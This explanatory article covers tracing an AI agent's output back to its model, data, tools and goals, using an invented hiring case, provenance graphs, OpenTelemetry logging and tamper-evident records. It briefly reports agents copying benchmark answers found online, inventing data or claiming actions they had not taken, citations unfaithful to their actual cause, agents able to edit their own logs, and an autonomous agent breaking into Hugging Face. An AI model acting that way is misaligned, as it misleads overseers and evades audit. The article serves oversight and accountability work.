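# How to trace an AI agent's output back to the model, data, tools and goals behind it

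## What it means to trace an agent's output to its causes

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) and outside tools to take a series of steps towards an objective. Tracing an agent's output means working backwards from something it produced, such as an answer, a payment or the rejection of a job application, to what caused it. Engineers do this to find faults, and auditors do it to check that a firm followed its rules. People affected by a decision may want to know whether they have grounds to contest it.

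### Agents and runs

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems that pursue goals, which users often set in ordinary language, with the help of tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The tools and the code that connects them to the model are called scaffolding. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies four tests rather than choosing among the existing definitions. An agent must work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions across related tasks. The index also includes only general-purpose products, so it would exclude a system that only sifts job applications, although tracing that system's output raises the same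 problems.

A run is one execution of an agent, from the request that starts it to its last output or action. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task, the set-up of its tools, and any standing instructions. In each step of the loop, the model writes text, which usually contains a tool call. The scaffolding carries out the call and feeds the result or error message into the next step. The loop continues until the agent judges that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. It may last a handful of steps or thousands, and it may involve sub-agents, which are further agents that take over part of the work. A run's trace consists of its recorded items: instructions, documents, tool calls and their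 results, messages, and outputs.

Consider an invented example. A recruiter asks an agent for a shortlist of five from 240 applicants for a post as payroll manager. The agent returns five names and rejects applicant 117. During the run it read three things besides the applications:

- a document of hiring criteria, with a minimum of five years in payroll
- a report on the applicants' professional certificates, which a sub-agent summarised from web searches
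- a memory note from an earlier recruitment, to the effect that people with long gaps between jobs tended to leave early

The agent also had standing instructions from its operator, the company that runs the recruiting service, which wants a reason for every rejection. Applicant 117 has four years of payroll experience, preceded by a fourteen-month employment gap. The agent's stated reason for the rejection, citing the criteria, is insufficient payroll experience, but one of the five people on the shortlist also has four years.

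### Why the answer is not enough

The stated reason is true and the criteria support it, yet someone else with four years got through. Several different causes could have produced the same list of five names. The memory note may have made the difference, the sub-agent's summary may have left out a certificate, or the model may have learned a bias against career gaps during training.

A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with known answers, usually scores only the final result, not how the agent reached it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that repairs a software bug may have understood the fault or may have copied the repair from the project's version history. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a search of its test-run logs that turned up eight cases in which agents had found the benchmark's answers online.

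Breaches of procedure seem to be far more common than that. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, then checked the successful runs for violations: disallowed actions, misstated policies, invented data, claims of actions the agent had not taken, and disregard of the customer's wishes or questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs, depending on the model and the setting, contained at least one violation. This measure is strict, since one slight breach counts as much as a serious one. A language model judged the runs, but the team reviewed all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and upheld about 94% to 95% of the verdicts. Newer models may commit fewer violations, but we couldn't tell from a success score alone.

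### The links to be traced

For applicant 117, five kinds of link could lead back from the rejection:

- Model version: which model, with which settings, wrote the text at each step. The sub-agent may have run on a different one.
- Training data: what the model had absorbed before the run began, including any association between career gaps and poor work.
- Retrieved data and memory: the criteria, the applications and the note from the earlier recruitment.
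- Tools and other agents: the web search, and the sub-agent whose summary stood between the agent and the pages themselves.
- Objective: what the agent was pursuing. The recruiter and the operator each supplied part of it, but an aim can also enter through a text the agent reads, or come from training.

The trace of a run covers these links unevenly. It can hold a copy of every document the agent read but contain nothing about training, which happened months earlier in another company's data centre. More than one link can also explain the same output. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that names Berlin. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have known the answer from training and then looked for something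 to cite, and its answer and citation would be identical in both cases.

### A vocabulary for provenance

Provenance is the history of what went into a thing, what happened to it, and who was responsible. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such histories in *PROV-DM* (2013), and later work on AI agents builds on it. The vocabulary has three basic terms. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a car. An activity occurs over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, so the recruiter and the operator are agents too. When the subject is AI agents, calling this wider category "responsible party" avoids confusion.

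In the example, applicant 117's application is an entity and the ranking of the applicants is an activity. In the vocabulary's terms for relations, the ranking *used* the application and *generated* the shortlist. The agent acted by *delegation* from the recruiter, and the sub-agent by delegation from the agent. Under W3C's definition, whoever delegates keeps some responsibility for the result.

*Derivation*, where one entity comes from another, is harder to establish. If an artist mixes a paint during a session but never puts it on the canvas, the session used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. W3C therefore treats use followed by generation as necessary but not sufficient for derivation, and leaves open how to establish the rest.

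That gap matters when the activity is a call to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the vocabulary to AI agents, with prompts and responses as entities and each model call or tool execution as an activity. The paper applies it to a planned metal 3D-printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, in which an agent chooses the control settings for each layer. Each choice feeds into the next, so an early error can spread through the whole part. The record is meant to show, among other things, which input data led an agent to a particular decision. By W3C's reasoning, however, a record of uses and outputs can only narrow the answer to the inputs the agent had, any of which may have had no effect on the decision.

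### Four families of relation

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, builds on the W3C terms and adds the relations needed for agents. It represents a run as a provenance graph, in which the nodes are the run's items and steps and labelled edges show how they are related. A tool call and its result are separate nodes, though an ordinary log often puts both on one line. The nine possible edge labels fall into four families, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

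- Semantic support concerns what two items say. The application from number 117, with its four years in payroll, supports the claim that this person falls short of five. Anyone who compares the two texts can decide the matter, and the answer would be the same if the agent had never opened the application. Contradiction belongs to this family as well.
- Content derivation holds when one text is a reworking of another. The sub-agent's report derives from the web pages it condensed. If the sub-agent garbled them, the report still derives from them, although they no longer support it.
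- Causal dependence is a matter of what would have happened otherwise. If the agent would have shortlisted applicant 117 without the memory note, the ranking depended on the note. Wang and colleagues separate this from triggering, where one thing makes a step happen at all, as when a failed web search sets off a second one.
- Procedural dependence covers what the software did with the items. The scaffolding handed the criteria to the ranking step, and the ranking step produced the shortlist. Neither fact implies that the criteria made any difference.

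The causal family is based on counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output would have been different, or less likely, if the item had been absent or changed. Investigators test for this by replay, which means running the agent again from a recorded state, and in particular by ablation, which is a replay with one item removed or changed.

The nine relations do not include order in time, because one step can follow another without depending on it. Suppose the web report arrived at 10:02 and the agent dropped applicant 117 at 10:03. The agent already had the criteria, the application and the memory note, and might have dropped the applicant whatever the report contained. Even when a step takes in ten documents, it may depend on only one of them. Wang and colleagues therefore record time as a stamp on each node and never draw an edge for it. If the graph has no edge between two steps, nobody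 has established a dependence between them, but one may still exist.

The order of events can rule out a cause, however. Under W3C's definition of use, an entity cannot affect an activity before the activity begins to use it. If the agent opened the web report only after dropping applicant 117, the report cannot have caused that decision unless its contents had already reached the agent another way.

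The cause of an output may also differ from its justification. Suppose an ablation shows that the agent rejects applicant 117 when the memory note is present and puts the applicant on the list when it is removed. The note then caused the rejection, but it doesn't justify the stated reason, because a gap between jobs has no bearing on whether somebody has five years in payroll. The note itself may also rest on two people who happened to leave. The criteria do support the finding of insufficient experience, but they may not have caused the rejection. If the agent rejects applicant 117 with or without them, they didn't decide the case. A recruiter who has to defend the rejection will look for justification, but applicant 117 needs the cause to find out whether the career gap counted.

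### Recorded, inferred and declared links

Links also differ in how we learn of them, which determines how far we can rely on them. A recorded link is a relation that the software running the agent logged at the time, such as "this call returned this result". Relying on it requires only that the log be complete and unaltered. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, links to what the agent used and what it generated are always recorded. A trigger can also be recorded if the software starts a step by a fixed rule, such as retrying after every error.

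An inferred link is one that a person, a model or an experiment establishes afterwards. To establish semantic support, someone has to read both texts and judge them against a threshold set in advance, and it helps to know how often two judges agree. To establish causal dependence, the investigator usually has to rerun the agent or trace the flow of data through the system. Blame is also inferred. A log can record the message the sub-agent sent, but not whether the shortlist would have been different without it.

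A declared link is one that the agent itself asserts, such as a citation or a stated reason. Wang and colleagues rank these as the weakest kind of link. The same applies to the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, since it is more text from the model and not an observation of the computation behind the output. An investigator has to check a citation before relying on it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They found that most evaluations check for support but not for a causal effect.

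Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a model's citations can be shifted from one passage to another. They had a small language model answer questions from five passages, with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence in the model's answer onto the end of a passage it had not cited, and ran the model again with everything else unchanged. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, whose only connection with the answer was the four added words.

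The citation moved in this way for 14% to 15% of the sentences on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set that drew on other web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. The models are small, and the experimenters switched off the agents' own searching, so the rates may not apply to a current commercial agent. The rates also depend heavily on method. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported up to 57% with a much larger model. Khan and Bhuyan added a control run without the planted words and found that, in one version of their test, an apparent rate of 79% to 90% came from how they had picked the passages.

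The agent's citation of the hiring criteria is a declared link, which on its own is poor evidence that the criteria decided the case of applicant 117. More detailed logging would not settle the matter, because no log shows what the agent would have decided under different criteria. Wang and colleagues conclude that anyone building an agent that auditors will later examine should log each step and spend the rest of the budget on the means to replay runs and on an agreed procedure for judging support.

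## Recording a run so that it can be reconstructed

An investigator looking into the rejection of applicant 117 will probably start weeks after the run. By then the web pages may have changed, the recruiter may have edited the hiring criteria, and the agent's memory will hold newer notes. A replay needs all of these as they were during the run, so the software has to save them while the agent works.

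### What to capture

The most important item to record is the exact context of each model call: all the text the model received, in order. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffolding rebuilds the context for each one from the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the documents and the earlier steps. It may shorten a long web page or replace old steps with a summary, so a saved copy of the conversation would not show whether the memory note was still in the context when the agent dropped applicant 117.

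The rest of the list is easier to overlook:

- Settings: the name of the model that answered, the temperature (which controls how random its choices are) and any random seed.
- Tool arguments and results: the sub-agent's search terms and the pages that came back. The same search a month later may return different pages.
- Document versions: the wording of the criteria as the agent read them. A file name is no help if the recruiter has since changed five years to three.
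- Approvals: who approved a step, when, and what they had in front of them. A recruiter who accepted five names without seeing the reasons for the rejections did not approve those reasons.
- Identifiers: a run number that the main agent and the sub-agent share, and a pointer from each step to the step that started it.
- Synchronised times: timestamps from clocks that agree with each other.

Without synchronised clocks, an investigator can't rely on the logged order of events to rule out a cause. If the log shows the web report arriving a minute before the agent dropped applicant 117, but the sub-agent's clock was two minutes behind the agent's, the report arrived a minute after the decision and couldn't have caused it. The pointers between steps help, since no step can begin before the one that started it, but they don't show the order of two steps that ran in parallel.

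### Traces and spans

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for the records software keeps of its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation. Each span has a name, start and end times, its own identifier, its parent span's identifier, and a list of attributes. Spans that share a trace identifier form a tree, which OpenTelemetry calls a trace, although it may contain none of the documents or messages that a full trace of the run would include.

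OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define spans for model calls, retrievals and tool executions. A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds the creation and invocation of agents. Under these conventions, part of the hiring run might look like this:

```
invoke_agent shortlister
├── retrieval hiring-criteria
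├── retrieval recruitment-memory
├── chat model-A                    (requests a certificate check)
├── invoke_agent certificate-checker
│   ├── chat model-B
│   ├── execute_tool web_search
│   └── chat model-B                (writes the summary)
└── chat model-A                    (writes the shortlist)
```

The tree gives the structure of the run. Most of what the agent read and wrote is optional:

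| Span | Recorded where available | Recorded only by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, requested and responding model, settings, token counts | Instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |
| Agent invocation | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | Input messages |
| Retrieval | Identifier of the data source | Search query; documents retrieved |
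| Tool execution | Tool's name, identifier of the call | Arguments and result |

With the default settings, the log would record that the agent consulted its memory and that the sub-agent searched the web, but it would not include the note or the search terms.

Turning on the optional fields doesn't capture everything on the list either. For each retrieved document, OpenTelemetry specifies at least an identifier and a relevance score, which aren't enough to establish the document's wording. None of its eight standard operation names covers human approval, but developers may add their own names, so a team that wants approvals in the tree has to add them.

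### Content recorded only by choice

The default exists because prompts and outputs are often large and sensitive. OpenTelemetry cites storage costs, regulation and the need to give some people access to operational data and others access to user data. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) adds that a tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than a company's own database. The prompts in the hiring run contain up to 240 people's employment histories.

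OpenTelemetry gives developers three options: record no content, record it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. It recommends the third for live systems that handle sensitive data or large amounts of data, because the external store can have its own access rules. But its documentation still lists a common way to write those references as a to-do, so an investigator may have to learn each firm's method.

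The stored text may also differ from what the model received. The conventions let the recording software filter or shorten messages, and the code that uploads them can change them before upload. This can protect privacy, but if the operator removes employment dates from the stored applications, applicant 117's fourteen-month gap is lost, and a replay from that record can't test whether the gap affected the result.

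Products that support OpenTelemetry differ in what they export by default, so a buyer can't tell from that support alone whether a product's runs can be reconstructed. Anthropic's kit for building agents sends no telemetry until the developer switches it on and chooses a destination. The agent product OpenClaw exports spans without prompts, responses, or tool inputs and outputs unless someone changes the default. Anthropic's add-ins for Excel, Word and other Office programs send all of that content once an organisation has set up a collector to receive it.

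Token counts, which the software records by default, can be used as a rough check that the stored context is complete. If the stored context comes to 20,000 tokens and the span lists 30,000, something is missing. But as Holloran points out, model companies count tokens differently. OpenAI's input figure includes tokens read from a cache, while Anthropic's leaves them out. OpenTelemetry specifies the total, so software that copies Anthropic's figure unchanged will report far too few tokens for a long, heavily cached context.

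### Are the conventions stable?

Both official documents give the conventions' status as "Development", which means that names and structures may still change, although a June 2026 page from Business Tech Navigator announced a stable release. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, and the old address now holds only a notice of the move (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and found no official release in the new repository by 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran reported that everything in it was still in Development. Business Tech Navigator may have mistaken the move for a release.

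Runs are harder to reconstruct when old and new records use different names for the same thing. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* lists the changes by version. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and replaced the separate event for each message with three combined fields. OpenTelemetry tells existing recording software to keep the older names by default, so both sets will be in use for some time. The setting that turns on content recording also seems to have changed, since Greptime gave it one name in May and Holloran gave it another in December. A team that upgrades and keeps its old settings could stop recording content without noticing. It makes sense to store the version of the conventions with every run and to check occasionally that content is still being recorded.

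### PROV-AGENT and the Model Context Protocol

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The agent's software sends a server the name of a tool and its arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. Because every call has the same form, the same code can record calls to many tools.

Greptime describes how an agent and the MCP server it calls can still generate separate span trees, with nothing to connect them. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP, the agent's software sends its trace identifier with the request, so that the server's span sits beneath the agent's. This works only if both sides follow the conventions, and a server that belongs to another company may not.

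PROV-AGENT, Souza and colleagues' extension of the W3C provenance vocabulary, records at the same point but produces a provenance graph. It represents the AI agent as a subtype of W3C's responsible party, and the model's details, prompts and responses as entities. Edges link each tool execution to the agent that carried it out and to the model calls that informed it. Other edges link each model call to the prompt and model it used and to the response it generated.

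The software behind it, Flowcept, creates an entry for the agent when the MCP server starts. The developer then adds one line of code above each tool, which makes Flowcept save the tool's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. A wrapper around the language model saves the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature. Flowcept records ordinary steps in the same graph. Souza and colleagues argue that existing agent frameworks keep prompts and responses separate from the rest of the work, which makes it hard to see what an agent's decision led to. In the hiring case, a joint graph could link the memory note to the shortlist, and the shortlist to the email rejecting applicant 117.

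The team's evaluation was a demonstration. They built a workflow that imitates the planned metal-printing process, spread over devices near the printer, a supercomputing centre and a cloud service running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The live connection from the printer's sensors to the simulation was still under development. They then showed how the graph would answer five queries:

1. What is the full history of a decision, back to the first input?
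2. What did the agent decide at layer 2, what were the scores of the options, and what was its reasoning?
3. What prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision?
4. Which later steps did a decision influence?
5. Where did faulty data come from, and how far did it spread?

For each query, the paper describes the path through the graph, and for the third it also shows the answer in a chat window. It gives no figures for how many events the software missed, how much the software slowed the workflow, or how often its answers were right. The demonstration makes a good case that one graph can hold both kinds of step, but a weaker case that the graph shows what caused what. The "reasoning" in the second query comes from the model's own response, so it is a declared link. The fourth query follows edges for use and generation, so it returns every later step that received the decision, whether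 or not the decision affected that step. The prototype also stores only the agent's identifier and name, although the design allows for the versions of the model and tools.

### Where to record

Flowcept records inside the agent software, the only place with direct access to everything the scaffolding does, including how it assembled the context, which memory it searched and what a local tool returned. It misses any tool without the extra line of code and any model call that bypasses the wrapper. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that each agent framework needs its own recording code, which engineers must write, test and maintain as the framework changes. The project has been trying out AI agents for much of that work, with engineers reviewing the results.

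A gateway is a server through which a company routes its traffic to models, and sometimes to MCP tools. It can record every request that passes through it, whichever team wrote the agent. Wang, writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, concedes that a gateway's record of an agent is incomplete, because planning, retrieval and tool use inside the application never reach it, and some calls may bypass it. For applicant 117, a gateway that stores content would have the text of the memory note, because it was part of the prompt, but might not have the file the text came from or the search that found it.

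Model companies can also record at their own end. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced OpenTelemetry traces from the company's model interface, hosted agents and developer kits. Smith (2026) describes the feature as a public beta in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*. For a plain model call, recording at the company's end, much like recording at a gateway, can't cover what the customer's software did between calls.

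The lowest level of recording is the operating system. Linux's eBPF facility runs small monitoring programs inside the system's core, and OpenTelemetry released version 1.0 of its own eBPF tool in 2026. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News*, the tool can now add trace identifiers to logs a company's services already write. Monitoring at this level can record files opened, programs started and network connections made, including those the agent software failed to report. If the agent ran a command that copied all 240 applications to another folder, this may be the only record of it.

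An operating-system monitor can show that the agent's process opened the memory file at 10:01, but not whether the note went into the context or which model call triggered the read. Agent software normally encrypts its traffic to the model, so unless the monitor reads the data before encryption, it records the connection but not the prompt. It also covers only the machines it runs on, so it misses a sub-agent hosted by another firm.

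For a hiring agent, recording inside the software has to come first, because no other level has the document versions and the approvals. A gateway is an easy way to check that record for gaps. If the gateway counted forty model calls and the agent's own record has thirty-eight, the record is missing two calls.

### What full capture costs in storage

If each context is stored whole at 4 bytes a token, a run of forty model calls with an average context of 30,000 tokens takes up 40 × 30,000 × 4 bytes, or 4.8 MB. An operator with 10,000 such runs a day would add 48 GB a day, or about 8.8 TB over 183 days.

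Most of that is repetition, because each context is usually the previous one plus a few new items. Suppose the context grows steadily from 10,000 tokens at the first call to 50,000 at the last, which keeps the average at 30,000. Storing the first context and then only the additions takes 50,000 tokens, or 0.2 MB, plus the final output. That is a twenty-fourth of the original figure.

| What the operator stores | Per recorded run | Total over 183 days | Runs it can reconstruct |
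|---|---|---|---|
| Every context whole | 4.8 MB | 8.8 TB | All |
| First context, then additions | 0.2 MB | 0.37 TB | All |
| Every context whole, for one run in ten | 4.8 MB | 0.88 TB | 10% |

The saving shrinks when the scaffolding shortens or summarises earlier steps, because the software then has to store a fresh copy of the context instead of just an addition. Four fresh copies of 30,000 tokens each would bring the run to 0.68 MB, still a seventh of the full amount. Storing additions is also more fragile than storing whole copies, which repeat much of the same text, because losing one addition damages every later context in the run. A partial remedy is to store a 32-byte fingerprint computed from the text of each full context, so that an investigator can check whether the reassembled version matches. Forty fingerprints add about 1.3 KB.

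These figures cover only text that reached the model. If the sub-agent fetched a long page and the scaffolding passed on only the first third, the rest needs separate storage, as do images and other files. Still, 8.8 TB fits on one large hard disk. Tracing services may charge far more than a disk costs, but for most operators the sensitivity of the text is probably a better reason to store less of it than its size.

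Sampling, which means recording only some runs, is a common way to reduce the volume of records. It works well for averages, so an operator can estimate how long runs take, or how often a tool fails, from one run in ten. It works poorly for rare faults. A fault that affects one run in a thousand would occur about ten times a day here, and the sample would miss every case on roughly one day in three.

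Sampling is even worse for an individual complaint. There would be only a 10% chance that any record exists of the run that rejected applicant 117 and 234 other people. Sampling would also use more than twice the storage needed to keep the additions from every run. Keeping only the runs that ended in an error would not help, because this one finished normally and returned five names.

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, code that uploads content to an external store should run whether or not the sampler keeps the span. An operator could therefore keep the text of every run and sample only the performance data. But the reference to the stored text is usually recorded on the span, which would be missing for nine runs in ten. The upload code would have to save the trace and parent identifiers with the text, or the investigator would have forty contexts and no record of which agent received them.

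## Keeping the record trustworthy without keeping too much

Suppose the operator stores every context, applicant 117 complains, and the operator produces a log in which the memory note never appears. The agent may never have read the note, or somebody may have deleted the entry later. Whoever administers an ordinary log can edit it, so the two cases look the same. This is a serious problem when the party under investigation holds the log, though it hardly matters to engineers looking for a fault in their own system.

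Wang and colleagues found this weakness in the tracing and provenance systems they compared, including PROV-AGENT. The published descriptions don't mention signing or any other protection against later changes, so on this evidence a trace deserves only as much trust as the party that holds it. However, a description can omit features that the software has, and the researchers don't claim that their survey covers everything.

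### Hash chains

The usual remedy starts with a hash, the kind of fingerprint that can confirm that a context was reassembled correctly. The same text always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format for agents with this rule:

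```
prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))
```

Each record stores a SHA-256 hash of the previous record, written as 64 hex characters. Before hashing, JCS puts the previous record in a standard form, because the same data with its fields in another order would give a different hash. The first record has no predecessor, so its hash field is empty.

Four records from the hiring run show that the agent read the criteria (1), read the memory note (2), received the certificate report (3) and wrote the shortlist (4). If the operator removes the note from record 2, record 3 still contains the hash of the old version, and anyone who recomputes the hash will find a mismatch. The operator can correct the hash in record 3, but then record 4 no longer matches, and every later record has to be corrected too.

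Somebody who controls the whole file can change a record and recompute all the hashes almost at once with a short program, and the new chain will pass the check. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package that chains an agent's records, and says that a chain kept only by its holder proves that nobody altered or reordered the records, though not that they are all there. This overstates what the chain proves, because the operator in Zorz's example, who deletes an embarrassing day and reseals the chain, could hide an edit the same way. The chain becomes evidence against its holder only when somebody else has a copy of its latest hash.

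Each of Sharif's chains also covers only one session, so an operator could delete the entire run that rejected applicant 117 without affecting any other chain. Deleting only the sub-agent's session would be easier to spot, because the main agent's record of the delegation has to point to that session.

### Merkle trees

To check an early record in a chain against a trusted final hash, an auditor has to read and hash every record after it, which could mean a million records. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until one hash remains, called the root. With four records, whose hashes are a, b, c and d, the tree looks like this:

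```
               root = H(P, Q)
              /              \
       P = H(a, b)        Q = H(c, d)
        /      \           /      \
       a        b         c        d
   record 1  record 2  record 3  record 4
```

Suppose an auditor already has the root and wants to check record 2. The operator hands over the record and two hashes, a and Q. The auditor computes b from the record, P from a and b, and the root from P and Q. If the result matches the root the auditor already has, record 2 was in the log in exactly this form when the software computed that root. Microsoft documents the same procedure for its signing transparency service, which ends with checking the service's signature on the recomputed root.

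Each further level doubles the number of records and adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for one record in a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The operator can therefore prove what the log contains about one run without showing the auditor any other records.

Neither structure proves that the record was complete or true when the software wrote it. If the scaffolding never logged the memory note, or logged a false version of it, every hash will still match. Such gaps do occur. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. Brian Kuan, the developer of halo-record, told Zorz in an interview that Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

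### Moving evidence out of the operator's hands

The cheapest protection is a witness, an outside party that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. The count will no longer match if the operator later deletes a run, and the hash will no longer match if it edits one. The interval matters, since a witness that receives these numbers at midnight can't detect a change the operator made at noon to a record from that morning. Kuan hopes to fund halo-record by selling a witness service, so he has a financial interest in this argument, but it holds regardless of who provides the service.

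A transparency service is a more formal kind of witness. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) specifies one, known as SCITT, that adds signed statements to a log from which nothing can be removed. The service returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is in the log, which anyone with the service's public key can check offline. A dishonest firm can still register a false statement, but it can't later withdraw it or deny having made it.

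A signature shows that the holder of a private key issued a record, so it protects the log against outsiders and stops the operator from disowning a record it has already handed over. But an operator who holds the key can alter a record it has kept to itself and sign it again. Sharif therefore recommends that an independent recorder, such as a gateway, sign with its own key. Signing every record can also take too much computation. *PALA-1 Audit Records* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) rules it out for modest hardware that writes thousands of records in a session. Signing only the root of a tree would take far less, but it would leave the records unsigned until the software computed the root.

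Attestation addresses a different weakness, that the recording software itself may be rigged. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe it as evidence of what was running, and in what configuration, when the recorded action took place. Typically a chip in the machine measures the software and signs the measurement. An auditor could then confirm that the operator ran the published recorder, not a version that drops memory notes, but couldn't tell from the measurement whether the notes were true.

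An agent that can run commands can also edit any file its account can edit, including its own log, so the recorder needs a separate account and storage that accepts new records but blocks changes and deletions. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) recommends write-once storage for archived logs. Sharif allows an agent to record itself in deployments with little identity checking, but asks the agent to declare that it is doing so in the first record of the session.

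Completeness remains the hardest property to establish. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires one record before and another after any action that changes something outside the agent, such as the email rejecting applicant 117. A crash between the two would leave an unmatched record for an investigator to find. However, the field marking a record as written beforehand is only the recorder's own claim unless an outside timestamp supports it.

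Records kept by other parties are probably a better check. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, the user, the agent and each outside service record their own side of an interaction under a shared identifier. Comparing the search company's records with the operator's log would reveal gaps, much as a gateway's count of model calls does. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design fails if a service refuses to record or all the parties collude.

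### The standing of the Internet-Drafts

Several of these proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and each version expires after six months. Individuals submitted the 2026 drafts on agent audit records, and the IETF has not endorsed them. If a draft lists "Standards Track" as its intended status, that is only its author's aim.

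The drafts overlap considerably. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) would put records of an agent's actions in independent custody and register them with a SCITT service, while *The Agent Record* (1F916 Maintainer, 2026) has witnesses countersign an agent's log. In May 2026, Kühlewind requested a session to form an IETF working group on agent auditing (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The group might have brought such efforts together, but the IETF declined the request in July.

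The SCITT architecture is much further along. The IETF published it as a Proposed Standard in June 2026, although its use cases come from software supply chains. A developer who wants protected agent records today can use a standard for the log, but has to choose among competing drafts for what goes into it.

### What a full trace gives away

The trace of the hiring run contains the applicants' employment histories and may include cover letters that mention an illness or a pregnancy. It also contains the operator's standing instructions, which a competitor might like to read, and perhaps the access key that the sub-agent uses for web searches. An intruder would find all of this in one place, when they might otherwise have to break into several systems. Wang and colleagues warn that minimisation, keeping no more than the purpose requires, conflicts with tamper-evidence, because a verifier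 may need to check exactly the material that was withheld.

Sharif's version of minimisation is strict. Audit records must hold only hashes, not raw inputs and outputs, and a firm that wants to keep the text has to store it in a separate system with its own access controls. An investigator who had only the hashes and found a copy of the memory note could confirm that it was the one the agent read, but without a copy couldn't learn what the note said or replay the run.

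Redaction removes the sensitive parts and keeps the rest. To find them, Halo-record searches for patterns typical of common secrets and personal data, which should work for phone numbers and access keys. It will probably miss a sentence about cancer treatment, which has no fixed format. Replacing names with codes preserves more evidence, but then nobody can test whether an applicant's name affected the ranking.

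With access control, the operator keeps the text but might let only an investigator with a named case open the applications. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele add that the operator should also log when authorities use their right to see logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting sensitive tool results so that only a particular auditor can read them.

### Deleting the text and keeping its hash

EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, but removing a record breaks a hash chain. Sharif proposes replacing the record with a tombstone, which drops the content but keeps the identifiers and the original hash, so that a checker can continue past the gap. The gap and the stated reason for it stay visible, though the checker has only the operator's word for the reason. Kühlewind and Birkholz prefer to store the text outside the log from the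 start and register only its hash, so that deleting the text leaves the log intact.

A plain hash can still give away a short text. Sharif points out that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the content, but someone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. If a record contains the hash of a date of birth, anyone can hash all 36,500 or so dates in a century and see which one matches. The defence is a salt, a long random string that the software adds to the text before hashing and stores separately, so that nobody can test a guess without it.

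When the operator deletes the text, it must decide what to do with the salt. If it destroys the salt too, the hash reveals practically nothing about the content but can no longer be used to verify a copy. If it first gives applicant 117 the salt and the stored copy of the application, the applicant can later prove which version was in the log.

However, a hash cannot restore the data a replay needs. The agent compared 240 people, and applicant 117's best argument is that someone else with four years of experience was shortlisted. If that other person asks for erasure and the operator complies, the comparison is lost. The law lets a firm keep data it needs for legal claims, but the operator may not yet know that applicant 117 has a claim.

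### The model company's copy

The company that runs the model may hold its own copy of each prompt and response, which is valuable to an investigator because the operator can't edit it. Under OpenAI's standard terms in 2025, the company deleted most content from its programming interface after 30 days, and some business customers had agreements under which it retained none. That year, Anthropic extended retention to five years for consumers who let it train on their chats, and kept the 30-day period for those who refused. The model company's copy may therefore be gone by the time applicant 117 complains, regardless of what the EU AI Act requires of the operator's own logs.

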